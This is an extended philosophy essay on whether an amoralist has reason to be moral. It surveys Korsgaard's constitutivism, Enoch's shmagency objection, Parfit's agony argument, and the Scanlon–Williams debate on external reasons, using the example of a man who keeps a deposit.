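Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone doesn't require someone who acts on his own reasons to take account of other people's. Her argument starts from our ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. She imagines a lawyer who accepts Hume's theory of morality. A rich client has left his money to medical research, but the lawyer finds a later, valid will leaving it to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could destroy the later will without anyone knowing. The idea disgusts her, but she has learned from Hume that we disapprove of injustice because unjust acts *usually* do harm. This one would do good, so she would cure herself of the disgust if she could.

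The lawyer can then ask why doing good should matter to her either. Korsgaard thinks that other animals simply act on their desires, but that a human being who is reflecting can't act until she accepts some desire as a reason. We decide which desires to accept by relying on what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which we value ourselves and find our lives worth living, such as being a mother, a doctor or somebody's friend. This is why people say, "I couldn't live with myself if I did that." Korsgaard thinks we have an obligation not to do things that would cost us such an identity.

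It's clear that the man with the deposit has some identity of this sort, but not that it has anything to do with honesty. Korsgaard accepts that some people may value themselves only as managers of their own interests, which would make them egoists. To reach morality she needs a further argument:

1. Nobody can act for a reason without valuing some practical identity.
2. Every particular identity is optional, since friendships end and believers lose their faith. But we can't give up needing *some* identity, because this need comes from our being reflective animals, and that is our humanity.
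3. Our particular identities matter only if it matters that human beings have what they need in order to act and live.
4. So anyone who treats an identity as a source of reasons must also value his or her own humanity.

If a man thinks a car is worth having because he wants one, then according to Korsgaard he is treating his desire as important, and so treating himself as important. In a later restatement, *Valuing Our Humanity*, she writes that when we take what is good for us to be good absolutely, we express the value we place on ourselves.

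One objection is that a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. Aspirin is worth having only because people get headaches, and nobody values headaches. Korsgaard can answer that the man does more than rely on his humanity as a background condition. He treats his own wish as a good enough reason to act, which gives his humanity an authority that nobody gives to headaches. That is a fair answer, but the man may think the wish is a good enough reason *for him* without having any opinion on whether his having a car is good absolutely.

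Even if he values his own humanity, he may not value that of the heirs. Korsgaard argues that he must, because reasons are not private. She doesn't appeal to consistency, because that would show only that he owed it to himself to treat the heirs well, and she wants to show that he owes it to them. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that there could be no language that only its speaker could, even in principle, understand, because the speaker could never be wrong about what a word meant. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of reasons. If a consideration can bind me, so that I go wrong by ignoring it, it must be possible for it to bind someone else.

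Korsgaard uses everyday examples. If someone calls your name in the street and you walk on, you are ignoring them, and you will probably shout that you're late for an appointment. You give them a reason because you have already taken their call as a reason to stop. When a student asks to see you and you settle on three o'clock tomorrow, you make one decision together, rather than each consulting your private interests and announcing the result. Finally, if you are tormenting a stranger, he can ask how you would like it if someone did that to you. You would resent it as well as dislike it, because you would think the other person had an obligation to stop. That obligation would exist because you are a person, and so is the stranger. Korsgaard thinks you could avoid concluding that you are obligated to stop tormenting him only by hearing his words as mere noise.

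The fact that people find it hard to ignore one another doesn't show that they must share one another's reasons. A con man can't hear his victims' words as noise, because he has to understand what they want and why in order to deceive them. Yet he doesn't take their wish to keep their savings as a reason to leave them alone. The heirs also haven't asked the man with the deposit for anything, since they don't know the money exists. Korsgaard could tell him to imagine them asking, but her argument works only if he thinks he would be *wronged* in their place, and he might expect only to be poorer and angry.

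### Cohen's Mafioso

The philosopher G. A. Cohen challenged Korsgaard with a different kind of character, an idealized member of the Mafia who lives by a code of strength and honor. He doesn't think that suffering is in itself a reason to help, or that a promise is in itself a reason to keep it. When the code demands something hideous and he is tempted to back out, he steels himself, because otherwise he would lose his sense of who he is. Korsgaard says obligations arise in just this way, from the threat of losing one's identity. If her theory explains why an honest woman must return a deposit, it seems to explain equally well why the Mafioso must commit murder.

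The Mafioso is in one respect a harder case than the man with the deposit, who may not have reflected enough to have any firm identity. Nobody could suspect this of someone who makes sacrifices for a code. Cohen suggested that Korsgaard had run into trouble by departing from Kant. Kant's free will gives itself the law of reason, which is the same for everyone, whereas Korsgaard's people get their laws from their identities, which differ. A person who makes a law for himself can presumably also repeal it.

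Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's obligations to his code are, in a sense, real, because he endorses the code and endorsement creates obligations. But she argued that we must keep reflecting until we reach an answer that leaves nothing more to ask. If he kept asking why strength and honor matter, he would come to the value of humanity and see that he has a deeper obligation to give up the code.

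Many people will dislike the idea that the Mafioso has any obligation to kill, even one that a deeper obligation defeats. A more serious problem is that Korsgaard's reply relies on the argument that anyone who reflects will come to value humanity in everyone. The Mafioso might conclude instead that a man without strength is nothing, and that most people are nothing. His view is repellent, but she has to show that it leaves open a question that her own view settles. It's also unclear why he should keep reflecting until there is nothing more to ask. Most of us don't do that when we decide what to have for lunch, and the man with the deposit may see no more need to do it when he buys a car.

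### Markovits and the value of whoever has the ends

Julia Markovits, in *Moral Reason* (2014), tries to reach Kant's conclusion while accepting a kind of reasons internalism. On her account, a person's reasons depend on the ends he already has and any further ends those commit him to. She relies only on *procedural* rationality, meaning rules such as consistency and coherence that apply whatever a person's ends are. So she can't simply say, as an externalist might, that a rational person would care about the heirs.

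Markovits also doesn't require that a reason be able to motivate the person who has it. We seem to act on some reasons better by not thinking about them. For example, a pilot making an emergency landing may do better if he keeps his mind off the passengers, though their lives are his reason to land safely. On her view, the man with the deposit could have a reason to return the money even if nothing would ever move him to do it, as long as his own ends commit him to valuing what the heirs need.

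Her argument that they do is close to Korsgaard's. The man thinks the car is worth getting only because he wants it. But his wanting it can make it worth getting only if he matters. If he asks what makes him matter, he will find nothing that the heirs lack, since they also have ends and care about reaching them. If he valued only himself, he would be drawing a line where there is no relevant difference, like someone who trusts a guess more because it is his own. Procedural rationality rules this out, so he must value the heirs too, and their need gives him a reason.

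If this is right, the indifference claim is false and the other three claims can all be true. Smith expects fully rational people to end up with the same desires, but Markovits explains more precisely where a coherent villain goes wrong. Even Street's Caligula treats his own ends as worth pursuing, and according to Markovits he can't do that without accepting that his victims matter.

But the comparison with guesses is doubtful. If one person believes it will rain and his neighbor believes it won't, they can't both be right, whereas two people bidding for the same painting need not disagree about anything. Wanting the car is like guessing only if it includes the judgment that everybody should recognize the value of his getting it, and an amoralist needn't make that judgment. He can also point to a difference between himself and the heirs that seems highly relevant to him, since he is the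 one who will drive the car. Markovits has a better case against a man who keeps the money because he thinks he *deserves* a car, since that man does claim something that other people should recognize.

### Why be an agent?

These arguments are similar enough to share the name constitutivism, though philosophers use it most often for Korsgaard's later work and similar theories. Constitutivists hold that some commitments come with being an agent at all. Someone who moves chess pieces wherever she likes isn't playing chess. Similarly, according to constitutivists, someone with no concern for certain standards would not be acting at all. They disagree about which standards these are. Korsgaard thinks that in acting we make ourselves into unified persons, which requires principles. David Velleman thinks that agents aim to make sense of what they do, and he claims only that this aim favors morality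 indirectly.

Ferrero's *Constitutivism, Moral* explains the appeal of theories that derive standards from agency itself. If they work, everyone must meet certain standards whatever they want, and no one has to believe in facts about reasons that hold independently of what agents are like. Aristotle also tried to derive standards from what we are, but he started from human beings, and an intelligent Martian could be an agent without being human.

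Constitutivists have to explain how anyone can act wrongly. If acting required obeying the moral law, a thief would not be acting, and we could hardly blame him for what he did. Korsgaard answers that the thief acts, but defectively, just as a leaky house is still a house, though a bad one by the standard that makes something a house. This explains how a thief can act at all, but the man with the deposit wanted a car and got one, and it isn't obvious what makes his action defective as an action.

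David Enoch raised a more general objection in 2006. He imagined a *shmagent*, who is like an agent but lacks whatever aim constitutivists say all agents have. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that he isn't really acting, he can reply, "Perhaps I can't act without aiming at self-constitution, but why should I act?" Nobody has to follow the rules of chess without a reason to play, and the rules don't supply that reason. Enoch thinks the same holds for agency. Constitutivists would first have to show that we have reason to be agents, and they couldn't get that reason from the nature of agency.

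Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, everything we do intentionally, including playing chess or giving it up, is an exercise of agency. Second, we can stop playing chess to consider whether it is worth playing, but we can't stop being agents to consider whether agency is worth it, because asking for reasons and weighing them is what agents do. People can leave agency by taking a sleeping pill or killing themselves, but someone deciding whether to do so is still looking for a good enough reason, and so is still an agent. A shmagent who demands a reason to act is therefore already taking part in the practice he says he doesn't care about.

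Enoch answered in 2011 that this treats the problem as a debate to be won against the shmagent. Suppose a philosopher argues, in a paper, that writing papers corrupts philosophy and that we should write only books. She is being inconsistent, but if her argument is good, the rest of us still have to worry about our papers. Similarly, even if no shmagent can state his case without acting like an agent, we still want to know whether the standards of agency deserve our respect. Enoch also describes a reluctant patriot, who thinks nationalism is unjustified but can't help being stirred by the anthem or caring how his country's tennis team does. Pointing out that he does care doesn't tell him whether he should.

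Ferrero accepts part of this. He agrees that being stuck with a motive doesn't justify it, and that an agent can sensibly ask whether to go on being one. But the patriot can judge his patriotism by other standards he accepts, such as his views about justice. An agent who asks whether to be an agent has no standards outside agency to use, so being able to ask the question doesn't count against the standards he has. Critics would have to find an inconsistency in those standards. This reply seems right, but Ferrero claims only a limited role for it. In *The simple constitutivist move* (2019), he calls the appeal to inescapability "at best a defensive move". It may stop the shmagent from asking his question, but it gives agents no positive reason to respect the standards.

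Other philosophers think both sides are wrong about where these standards get their authority. Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), argues that it never depended on our being unable to escape agency. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This is plausible, because parents have reasons to feed their children even if they had no good reason to become parents. Leffler, in *New Shmagency Worries* (2019), revives the objection by considering shmagents who are not agents and are wondering whether to become agents. Ferrero would say that anyone who can wonder about this is already an agent, so the dispute is partly about how much it takes to count as one.

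Paakkunainen (2026), in *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, asks how we could know what agency is like well enough to build standards on it. She thinks that common negative assumptions about disability distort our ideas of what human agency involves, and may keep us from seeing that some disabled ways of acting are excellent. Her challenge doesn't suggest that callousness is an excellence, but it applies to anyone who describes how agents usually work and then calls everyone else defective. Constitutivists who say that an amoralist's agency is defective need some evidence for this besides the fact that most agents aren't like him.

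### How much comes with being an agent

The man with the deposit asks for reasons, weighs them and acts on them, so he is an agent, not a shmagent. Ferrero's reply to the shmagent therefore doesn't show that this man should return the money. To answer the man, constitutivists have to say which commitments agents can't avoid and show that these include moral ones.

Some commitment seems unavoidable. If the man said he intended to buy the car and knew he had to go to the dealer to get it, but never intended to go, we would doubt that he intended to buy it. He also can't ask what to do without treating some considerations as relevant. Enoch could point out that these standards may be incorrect even if we can't do without them. But that doubt doesn't help an amoralist, because it applies as much to his reasons for buying a car as to anyone's reasons for being honest. Michael Bratman, who defends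 a more modest theory, argues that our capacity to plan underlies both shared projects and control over our own lives. He thinks the norms of planning bind only people who have a reason to govern themselves, but that anyone who rejects these norms loses a great deal. The man has no wish to reject them, since he plans better than most people.

None of these commitments requires him to be honest. Ferrero mentions critics, such as Kieran Setiya, who think that the features shared by all agents are too few to support any substantial principles. Constitutivists can use a richer idea of agency, but then agency becomes easier to escape. If they say that an agent must give weight to other people's reasons, the man isn't an agent in their sense, and he can ask why he should be one instead of someone who plans just as carefully and keeps the money. They can't reply that he must be an agent in their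 sense to raise this question, because he needs only the ordinary ability to ask for reasons.

Michael Smith has tried to derive moral content from a fairly thin idea of agency. On his account, an ideal agent is very good at learning about the world and satisfying his desires. Since this takes time, the agent has to rely on his future self not to interfere with his present projects, and sometimes to help with them. Smith argues that an ideal agent must therefore want to protect and assist his own ability to know things and get what he wants. He then argues that it would be arbitrary to care about this ability only in oneself, so an ideal agent also wants to help other people and not interfere with them. Enoch calls the general idea behind constitutivism "natural and attractive", but he has criticized Smith's version too.

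The step from oneself to others is again the doubtful one. The man has an obvious reason to distinguish between his future self and the heirs. If his future self doesn't go to the dealer, he won't get the car, but he needs nothing from the heirs except that they never find out. To call the distinction arbitrary, Smith would have to say that the heirs' ability to get what they want matters as much as the man's own. Perhaps it does, but the man can be a perfectly competent agent without believing it.

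## Reasons that do not depend on caring

Smith, Gewirth and Korsgaard all looked for something in the man with the deposit that would commit him to caring about the heirs. Reasons externalists don't need to find it. They think the heirs' need for the money and their ownership of it count in favor of handing it over, whatever the man wants or could come to want. They resolve the contradiction among the four claims by giving up reasons internalism.

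Externalism also fits the way most people talk about wrongdoers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Williams observes that if all reasons depended on what people care about, a bank robber could show that he had no reason to stop just by showing that he didn't care about anything stopping would achieve. Most of us dislike that conclusion, but it might still be true, so Parfit began with a reason that has nothing to do with morality.

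### Pain on a future Tuesday

Parfit's agony argument, from *On What Matters* (2011), goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid being in agony later.
2. There could be someone who has no present desire to avoid later agony, and who would not acquire one by deliberating with full information.
3. If all reasons depended on people's present desires, or on what they would want after such deliberation, this person would have no reason to avoid the agony.
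4. So not all reasons depend on desires in that way.

Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, explains why agony is a better example than morality of a reason that does not depend on caring. Many philosophers who tie reasons to desires will accept that a callous person may have no reason to be moral. It is much harder to accept that a man who faces torture next week, and does not yet mind, has no reason to escape.

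In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, even though he knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that the calendar is a human convention. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, because he prefers the worse of two pains, and the fact that it will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

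Nobody is like this, but Parfit thinks the case helps us think about attitudes people do have. Most of us care more about the near future, and sometimes postpone an ordeal even though we know waiting will make it worse. In an interview, Parfit (1995) said that a delay won't make the ordeal "any less painful, or any less ours." He also imagined a man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away. This man would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven.

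An internalist can reply that the man with the strange attitude to Tuesdays cares about his pain on every other day and knows that Tuesdays are no different, so coherent deliberation might lead him to drop the exception. But the agony argument would work equally well with someone who didn't care about any of his future pain, and the reply would not apply to him because he makes no exception.

Sharon Street's answer is more defiant. She thinks that if the man's desires really are coherent, he may have reason to choose the agony, just as a coherent Caligula has reason to torture people. She suggests that we find this incredible because we haven't imagined the man in enough detail. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one interpretation on which his preferences change at midnight and he then bitterly regrets the operation he scheduled. On Monday he would have to plot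 against his Tuesday self, who would otherwise cancel it. This makes him seem less like a man with an odd taste and more like several people in conflict. But it doesn't make it easier to believe that he has no reason to spare himself, since the person he is plotting against will be him.

Sobel's answer is better. Parfit accepts that a sensation is agony only if the person who has it intensely dislikes it, but he denies that disliking is a kind of desire, partly because we can dislike a sensation only while we are having it, whereas we can desire things in the future. Sobel replies that this distinguishes dislikes from only some desires. He adds that a desire-based theory has good grounds for trusting dislikes, because people are never better informed about a sensation than when they are feeling it. On such a theory, the man's dislike on Tuesday could then give him a reason on Monday. Parfit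 objects that desire-based theories can count only present desires, but Sobel thinks this view of them is too narrow.

Sobel's theory keeps the link between reasons and desires, but it isn't the reasons internalism in the four claims. On Monday, the man has no concern that would lead him to avoid the pain, and he couldn't reach one by deliberating from the concerns he has. If he still has a reason to avoid it, Williams's kind of internalism is false.

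That still doesn't show that the man with the deposit has a reason to return the money. Unlike the Tuesday man, who will one day hate what he has done to himself, he will never mind what happens to the heirs. In 1984 Parfit called it irrational to care greatly about everybody who lives within a mile and very little about anyone who lives further away, because the line is arbitrary. But having no concern for other people at all, he wrote, "though deplorable, may not be irrational." The agony argument removes a general objection to external reasons, but externalists need something else to show that the heirs' need is such a reason.

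### Reasons as a basic idea

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon describes a reason as a consideration that counts in favor of something. He doesn't try to define a reason in other terms, because he thinks that if we ask how a consideration counts in favor of something, we can only answer that it does so by providing a reason. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, likewise treats the idea of a reason, like those of time and necessity, as too fundamental to explain in other words.

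Williams held that the man has a reason to return the money if sound deliberation would lead him from his present concerns to returning it. He thought it a serious weakness of externalism that its defenders had no comparable explanation of what it means to have a reason. Parfit replies that Williams has explained the wrong thing. Whether deliberation would move the man is a fact about his psychology, and we can know that fact and still ask whether it counts in favor of anything. Neither of them can settle the matter by appealing to a definition, because they disagree about what a definition would have to capture.

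If we adopt Scanlon's idea of a reason, we need another explanation of why people usually have reasons to do what they want. In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) concluded that we should regard *all* reasons as external, including the man's reasons to buy a car. In his later paper he explains that we tend to want things that are worth having, and that the features that make them worth having give us reasons to want and pursue them. When a reason does depend on a desire, the desire itself isn't the reason. The reason may be that getting what we want would give us pleasure, or that doing without it would distress or distract us.

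If this is right, the man has a reason to buy the car because he would enjoy it, not because he wants it. His enjoyment counts whether or not anyone endorses it, so it seems arbitrary to say that the heirs' need counts only if he endorses it. Stuart (2022), in *Externalism or Bust*, hopes that reasons can provide common ground with the amoralist in this way, since most people who doubt that they have reason to be moral accept that they have reasons to do other things.

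The argument is attractive, but the man can reply that his enjoyment is a reason for him because it is *his*, and that the heirs' need is a reason for the heirs. Parfit calls such reasons agent-relative. In 1984 he rejected the theory that a person has most reason to do whatever is best for himself, but he treated it as a serious rival to morality. So a man can accept external reasons and still be an egoist. Scanlon would reply by asking us to consider particular cases. If a stranger's child is choking and we can help, the child's danger seems to count in favor of helping just as directly as our own enjoyment counts in favor of buying a car. The only evidence for that is how it strikes us when we think carefully about it, but the evidence that our own enjoyment counts is of the same sort.

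Externalists also compare action with belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on internal and external reasons mentions a husband who believes, against all the evidence, that his wife is faithful. The evidence is a reason for him to change his mind, however much he would hate to. If reasons for belief don't depend on our wishes, perhaps reasons for action don't either. Internalists can answer that belief by its nature aims at truth while action aims at satisfying some desire, or that anyone who forms beliefs must have something like a desire for truth. The comparison shows that we readily accept the idea of reasons that don't depend on our wishes, but it doesn't show that the heirs' need is one of them. The man in the heirs' case already believes everything the evidence supports, including that they need the money.

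Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Moral Realism* (2003), holds that moral facts give people reasons by themselves, and that no science could discover them. J. L. Mackie doubted that the world contains anything like this. But Shafer-Landau has an argument that we are committed to such reasons whenever we blame people, which Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, summarizes as follows:

1. If someone has no reason to comply with a standard, it is unfair or confused to blame that person for violating it.
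2. It is neither unfair nor confused to blame people for violating moral requirements, even requirements that don't depend on their attitudes.
3. So people have reasons to comply with moral requirements, whatever their attitudes.

Finlay objects that "reason" can mean two things. Any standard supplies reasons of its own kind, so etiquette supplies reasons of etiquette and morality supplies moral ones. If the argument is about moral reasons in this thin sense, the man can accept the conclusion and still not care. If it is about reasons that no rational person could ignore, Finlay thinks we can coherently deny the first step. We might blame the man for doing what he morally ought not to do without thinking he had a reason of that stronger sort not to do it.

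This seems right as far as it goes. But most people who blame the man probably think he should have given the money back, not only that he broke a rule of morality, the way a guest might break a rule about forks. Shafer-Landau's argument shows how much they would have to retract if the man had no reason to return the money, though it doesn't prove that they are right.

### Conversion

Even if external reasons exist, we need to explain how people find out about them. Williams asked what a person would be coming to believe if he came to believe, correctly, that he had an external reason. He assumed that the person would have to reach this belief by deliberating correctly, and argued that correct deliberation has to start from what the person already cares about.

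John McDowell, in "Might There Be External Reasons?" (1995), questions the assumption. He agrees that someone like the man with the deposit couldn't reason his way to caring, but he thinks people can come to see a reason correctly without reasoning their way to it. Most of us learned as children to see other people's needs as reasons, through example and habit rather than argument. An adult who missed this upbringing might need something more like a conversion, after which he would see that he had had the reason all along.

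A man who has always heard jazz as noise may have good reason to listen to a certain record, because the music is wonderful, but no argument from his present tastes will convince him of it. Then a friend takes him to a concert, and he hears what other people hear. He thinks he has discovered that the record was good all along, and the quality of the music now explains why he listens. Similarly, if the man with the deposit had his conversion, the heirs' need would explain why he returned the money. This meets Williams's demand that a reason must be able to explain what someone does. It doesn't meet his further demand that the explanation involve sound deliberation starting from what the person already cared about, but McDowell sees no good ground for that demand.

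But people also convert to terrible things. A recruit to a violent sect may say, much as other converts do, that he finally sees what he had reason to do all along. McDowell doesn't think we can tell good conversions from bad ones from a neutral standpoint. We have to use our own best understanding of what matters, as we do when we judge that the jazz lover has learned something and the recruit has not. That may be the best anyone can do, but it doesn't help the man, who would need to have been converted already to make the judgment.

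McDowell connects a person's reasons with what an ideally virtuous person would be moved to do. According to the encyclopedia, a link like this can become trivial if "virtuous" just means moved by all the reasons there are. Williams also pointed out that people who aren't virtuous may have reasons that a virtuous person would lack. Someone who knows he can't stop after one drink has a reason to stay out of the bar, though a temperate person could go in. McDowell can avoid this problem by saying that a virtuous person would recognize the drinker's reason to stay away, even though she doesn't share it.

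### The man who is cruel to his wife

In "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame" (1989), Williams illustrates his doubt about external reasons with the example of a man who treats his wife badly. We tell him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, and he asks what it is. We say that she is his wife, and he replies that he doesn't care. We try everything we can think of, and find that nothing in his motivational set would lead him to treat her better.

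Williams thinks we can still call this man cruel, selfish and brutal, and say that it would be better if he were nicer to his wife. The externalist wants to say that he also has a reason to be nicer. Williams asks what this adds. It won't move the husband, who has already heard everything that might, and it doesn't seem to be another fact about how he behaves.

Scanlon answers that the other criticisms already imply the one Williams wants to leave out. To call the husband inconsiderate is to say that he fails to consider something he ought to consider when deciding what to do, such as his wife's unhappiness. Scanlon asks how it could be a defect in him not to see her unhappiness as a reason if it isn't one.

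An internalist could reply that the husband might be a bad husband without missing any reasons, just as a blunt knife is a bad knife. But the comparison fails because the husband understands that his wife is miserable and that he could make her life easier, and he decides not to bother. His fault lies in how he makes that decision, and it is hard to describe that fault without saying that he gives her misery less weight than it deserves. Foot said something similar about people who don't keep promises, but Scanlon doesn't need her claims about how the human species lives.

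Williams could still insist that words like "cruel" express *our* way of seeing the husband, and that this doesn't entitle us to make a claim about his reasons. Scanlon's other argument is about our own case. Suppose you think your wife's unhappiness is a reason for you to be kinder to her. You probably don't think it is a reason only as long as you care about her. If you imagine becoming as cold as the husband, you won't think it would then be fine to treat her as he treats his wife. You will think you would have become blind to something. If your reason wouldn't disappear when you stopped caring, it is hard to see why the husband should lack it merely because he doesn't care.

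Internalists can explain this too, by saying that when you imagine your own future coldness, you judge it by the concerns you have now. You do, but your judgment can still be right. The argument therefore has force for anyone who already thinks that other people's unhappiness matters. It has none for the husband, and Scanlon doesn't claim that it should.

Saying that the husband has a reason to be kinder also adds something to calling him brutal. He might cheerfully agree that he is brutal and ask why that matters. To say he has a reason is to deny that this is a good reply. It means that his wife's misery bears on his own decision about how to act, and so he has decided badly. That can be true even if it has no effect on him, just as good evidence is no weaker because a juror ignores it.

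### Missing a reason without being irrational

Williams suspected that people who believe in external reasons want to call the husband irrational but cannot justify doing so. Whether he is right depends on how we use the word "irrational".

In his 2001 paper, Parfit says that people's reasons depend on the facts, while their rationality depends on their beliefs. The man who jumps into a canal because he falsely believes his hotel is burning may be acting rationally, although he has no reason to jump. A patient who doesn't know that a dangerous treatment would save her life has most reason to take it, but she would be irrational to do so. Parfit adds that when we know all the relevant facts, what we have most reason to do is also what is most rational for us to do. The man with the deposit knows the relevant facts, so if he has most reason to return the money, returning it is also the most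 rational thing for him to do.

Scanlon uses "irrational" more narrowly. In the clearest cases, according to him, people are irrational when their attitudes conflict with their own judgments about reasons. Someone is irrational if she judges that she has overwhelming reason to see a doctor but doesn't form the intention to go, or if she keeps believing something she thinks the evidence has refuted. Someone who fails to see a reason has made a mistake, perhaps a dreadful one, but her attitudes may be consistent with one another.

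The two uses lead to different verdicts on some of the people discussed above. The table is for the case where externalists are right about what reasons these people have, and those reasons are decisive.

| Person | Does he go against a decisive reason? | Does he fail Parfit's 2001 test of rationality? | Is he irrational in Scanlon's narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guest who jumps from a hotel he wrongly thinks is on fire, not noticing that the canal is frozen | Yes | No | No |
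| A man who judges that he must return a deposit and keeps it anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The man with the deposit, who sees no reason to return it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays | Yes | Yes | Only if he himself judges that the day makes no difference |

As Scanlon uses the terms, the amoralist can have a decisive reason to be moral without being rationally required to be. Rational requirements apply to him only through his own judgments, and he has never judged that the heirs' need counts. This removes most of Williams's suspicion, because we can tell the husband that he has a reason to be kinder without implying a flaw in his logic.

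The dispute about the word "irrational" is partly verbal. Many people call it irrational to ignore an obvious and weighty reason. But in this sense of the word, we have to establish that the man has a decisive reason before we can call him irrational, so calling him irrational can't support the claim that he has one. Scanlon's narrower charge can be established from what the man himself thinks. Gewirth and Korsgaard hoped to establish such a charge against every amoralist. An externalist who follows Scanlon has given up on this, and can only say that the man is wrong about what matters.

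Suppose we convince the man that he has a decisive reason to give the heirs their money. If he then keeps it, he is irrational even by Scanlon's standard, like R. Jay Wallace's first version of Patrick, who accepts that an obligation counts strongly in favor of helping but isn't moved. Before our argument, the man was only callous. This has the odd consequence that an amoralist who wants only to be consistent has some motive to avoid such conversations.

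### Does "Why should I be moral?" rest on a mistake?

If reasons are basic, the only answer to someone who asks why he should return a deposit may be that it belongs to someone else. The English philosopher H. A. Prichard reached roughly this conclusion in "Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?" (1912). He thought that people start to wonder why they should do their duty, and want a proof, when they notice how much they must give up to do it. Philosophers usually try to give them one by arguing that doing their duty will either make them happy or bring about something good.

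Prichard thought that both answers fail. If we convince a man that paying his debts will make him happy, we may make him want to pay them, but we haven't shown that he *ought* to. And when we feel that we ought to pay a debt, we are not normally thinking about any good the payment will produce. Prichard concluded that we grasp obligations directly, by attending to the situation we are in. He compared doubts about duty to doubts about knowledge. If you doubt that you added up a column of figures correctly, a general theory of knowledge won't help you, and you need to add them up again. Likewise, if you doubt that you ought to return a deposit, you need to think again about the person who left it with you and what you undertook to do.

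Prichard's diagnosis fits someone whose sense of duty has wavered under temptation, but Tilley points out that it may not apply to Al. On the interpretation Tilley finds more plausible, Prichard's questioner wants proof that his supposed duties really are duties. Al already accepts his duties and wants to know whether they give him a reason to act.

On another interpretation, Prichard's argument is a dilemma. If we offer the questioner a moral reason, we assume exactly what he doubts. If we offer him some other kind of reason, such as self-interest, it won't be a reason to be *moral*. So nothing could count as an answer, and the question is a sham. Tilley replies that Al is willing to listen to moral reasons and would respect any that proved to be genuine. He suspects that the facts people call moral reasons may have no rational bearing on what he does, and that suspicion might be right or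 wrong.

According to Tilley, the most common way of dismissing the question appears in ethics textbooks. Some textbook writers suggest that asking for a moral reason to be moral is silly, because one can live as one morally ought only by being moral, and this is *obviously* a reason. Tilley objects that if the point were obvious, anyone awake and thinking clearly would see it. But many clear-headed philosophers deny that moral duties always bring reasons, and most who accept this claim think they have to argue for it.

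A defender of the textbooks might say that nearly everyone shares the intuition that the wrongness of an act is a reason not to do it. Tilley says that when he keeps Al's unusual psychology in mind, he doesn't have this intuition. He also thinks we would expect the intuition to be widespread even if it were false. People wish that everyone had reason to be moral, and their parents and teachers taught them to act as though everyone did. They also find it hard to imagine someone with no desires that morality would serve.

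This is a problem for externalists because they rely on intuitions of this kind. They can point out that parents also teach children that seven eights are fifty-six, and that this is no reason to doubt it. But we can check arithmetic in other ways. We can check the intuition about the heirs only by asking how well it fits with our other convictions about reasons, such as those about agony.

Tilley's question also shows why the distinction between reasons and rationality matters. He uses "practical reason" to mean a reason that a person can't be indifferent to without being open to rational criticism. Scanlon could therefore give Al only part of what he asks for, by saying that Al has strong reasons to be moral but can miss them without being irrational in the narrow sense. Al would presumably want to know how Scanlon can tell that the reasons are there. Scanlon, like Prichard, would point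 to the people Al cheats and what happens to them, but Al has already heard about them. The question is a good one, but an externalist should admit that it may have a true answer that gives Al no new grounds for accepting it.

### Would such reasons settle anything?

Some philosophers worry that facts about reasons would have no practical significance even if everybody knew them. Clarke-Doane (2026) gives a recent version of this worry in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. Timothy Williamson holds that many claims about what we ought to do are true whatever anybody thinks, and that we know a good number of them. Clarke-Doane agrees but argues that this kind of knowledge doesn't settle what to do.

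Suppose the man knows that he ought to return the money, in whatever sense of "ought" we like, including the sense of having most reason to. Clarke-Doane borrows the idea of a twin planet whose inhabitants use a word much like our "ought" for a different property. An act can then be one we ought to do but "twin-ought" not to do. The man might know both that he ought to return the money and that he twin-ought to keep it. Clarke-Doane says that he still has to decide which to go by.

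Telling the man that he ought to go by what he ought to do won't help him decide whether to give up the money, because it is also true that he twin-ought to go by what he twin-ought to do. Learning that the English word "ought" refers to one property and not the other won't help him decide either.

Clarke-Doane considers four replies:

- **Motivation.** An externalist might say that people can know what they ought to do and not be moved. Clarke-Doane answers that he isn't talking about motivation. The man's *question* about what to do remains open, however he happens to feel.
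- **Naturalness.** Perhaps "ought" marks a deeper division in reality than "twin-ought" does. Clarke-Doane cites Matti Eklund's example of two communities with different ideas of what is tasty. One community's word might happen to track a chemical element, but this wouldn't give its members better taste.
- **No twins.** Perhaps there are no twin properties. We would still have to ask whether to be guided by what we ought to do, or by other facts altogether. Clarke-Doane quotes Simon Blackburn's remark that "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it."
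- **No gap.** Perhaps knowing what one ought to do just *is* settling what to do. If "settling" describes a fact, then we can invent a twin for it too. If it means committing oneself to an act, then a commitment ends the deliberation, and not a piece of knowledge.

Clarke-Doane concludes that only non-cognitivists avoid the problem. They think that part of judging that one ought to return the money is deciding to return it.

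If the argument shows that external reasons are idle, it shows the same about internal reasons. On Williams's theory, too, whether returning the money would connect with what a person cares about is a fact, and she could ask what to do about that fact.

It is also unclear what the man is asking when he asks whether to do what he ought or what he twin-ought. If he wants to know which he has more reason to do, he knows that already. If he isn't asking about reasons, it is hard to see how an answer could be right or wrong, and then he doesn't lack any knowledge and only has to decide. Clarke-Doane would say that this is his point, but few externalists thought that knowledge was enough to settle what people decide. Scanlon thinks that someone who judges that she has decisive reason to do something is irrational if she doesn't intend to do it. Clarke-Doane replies to views like this that she might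 be perfectly "twin-rational". Like Enoch's shmagent, the twin-rational person shows that we can describe another standard, but we can do that without doubting our own.

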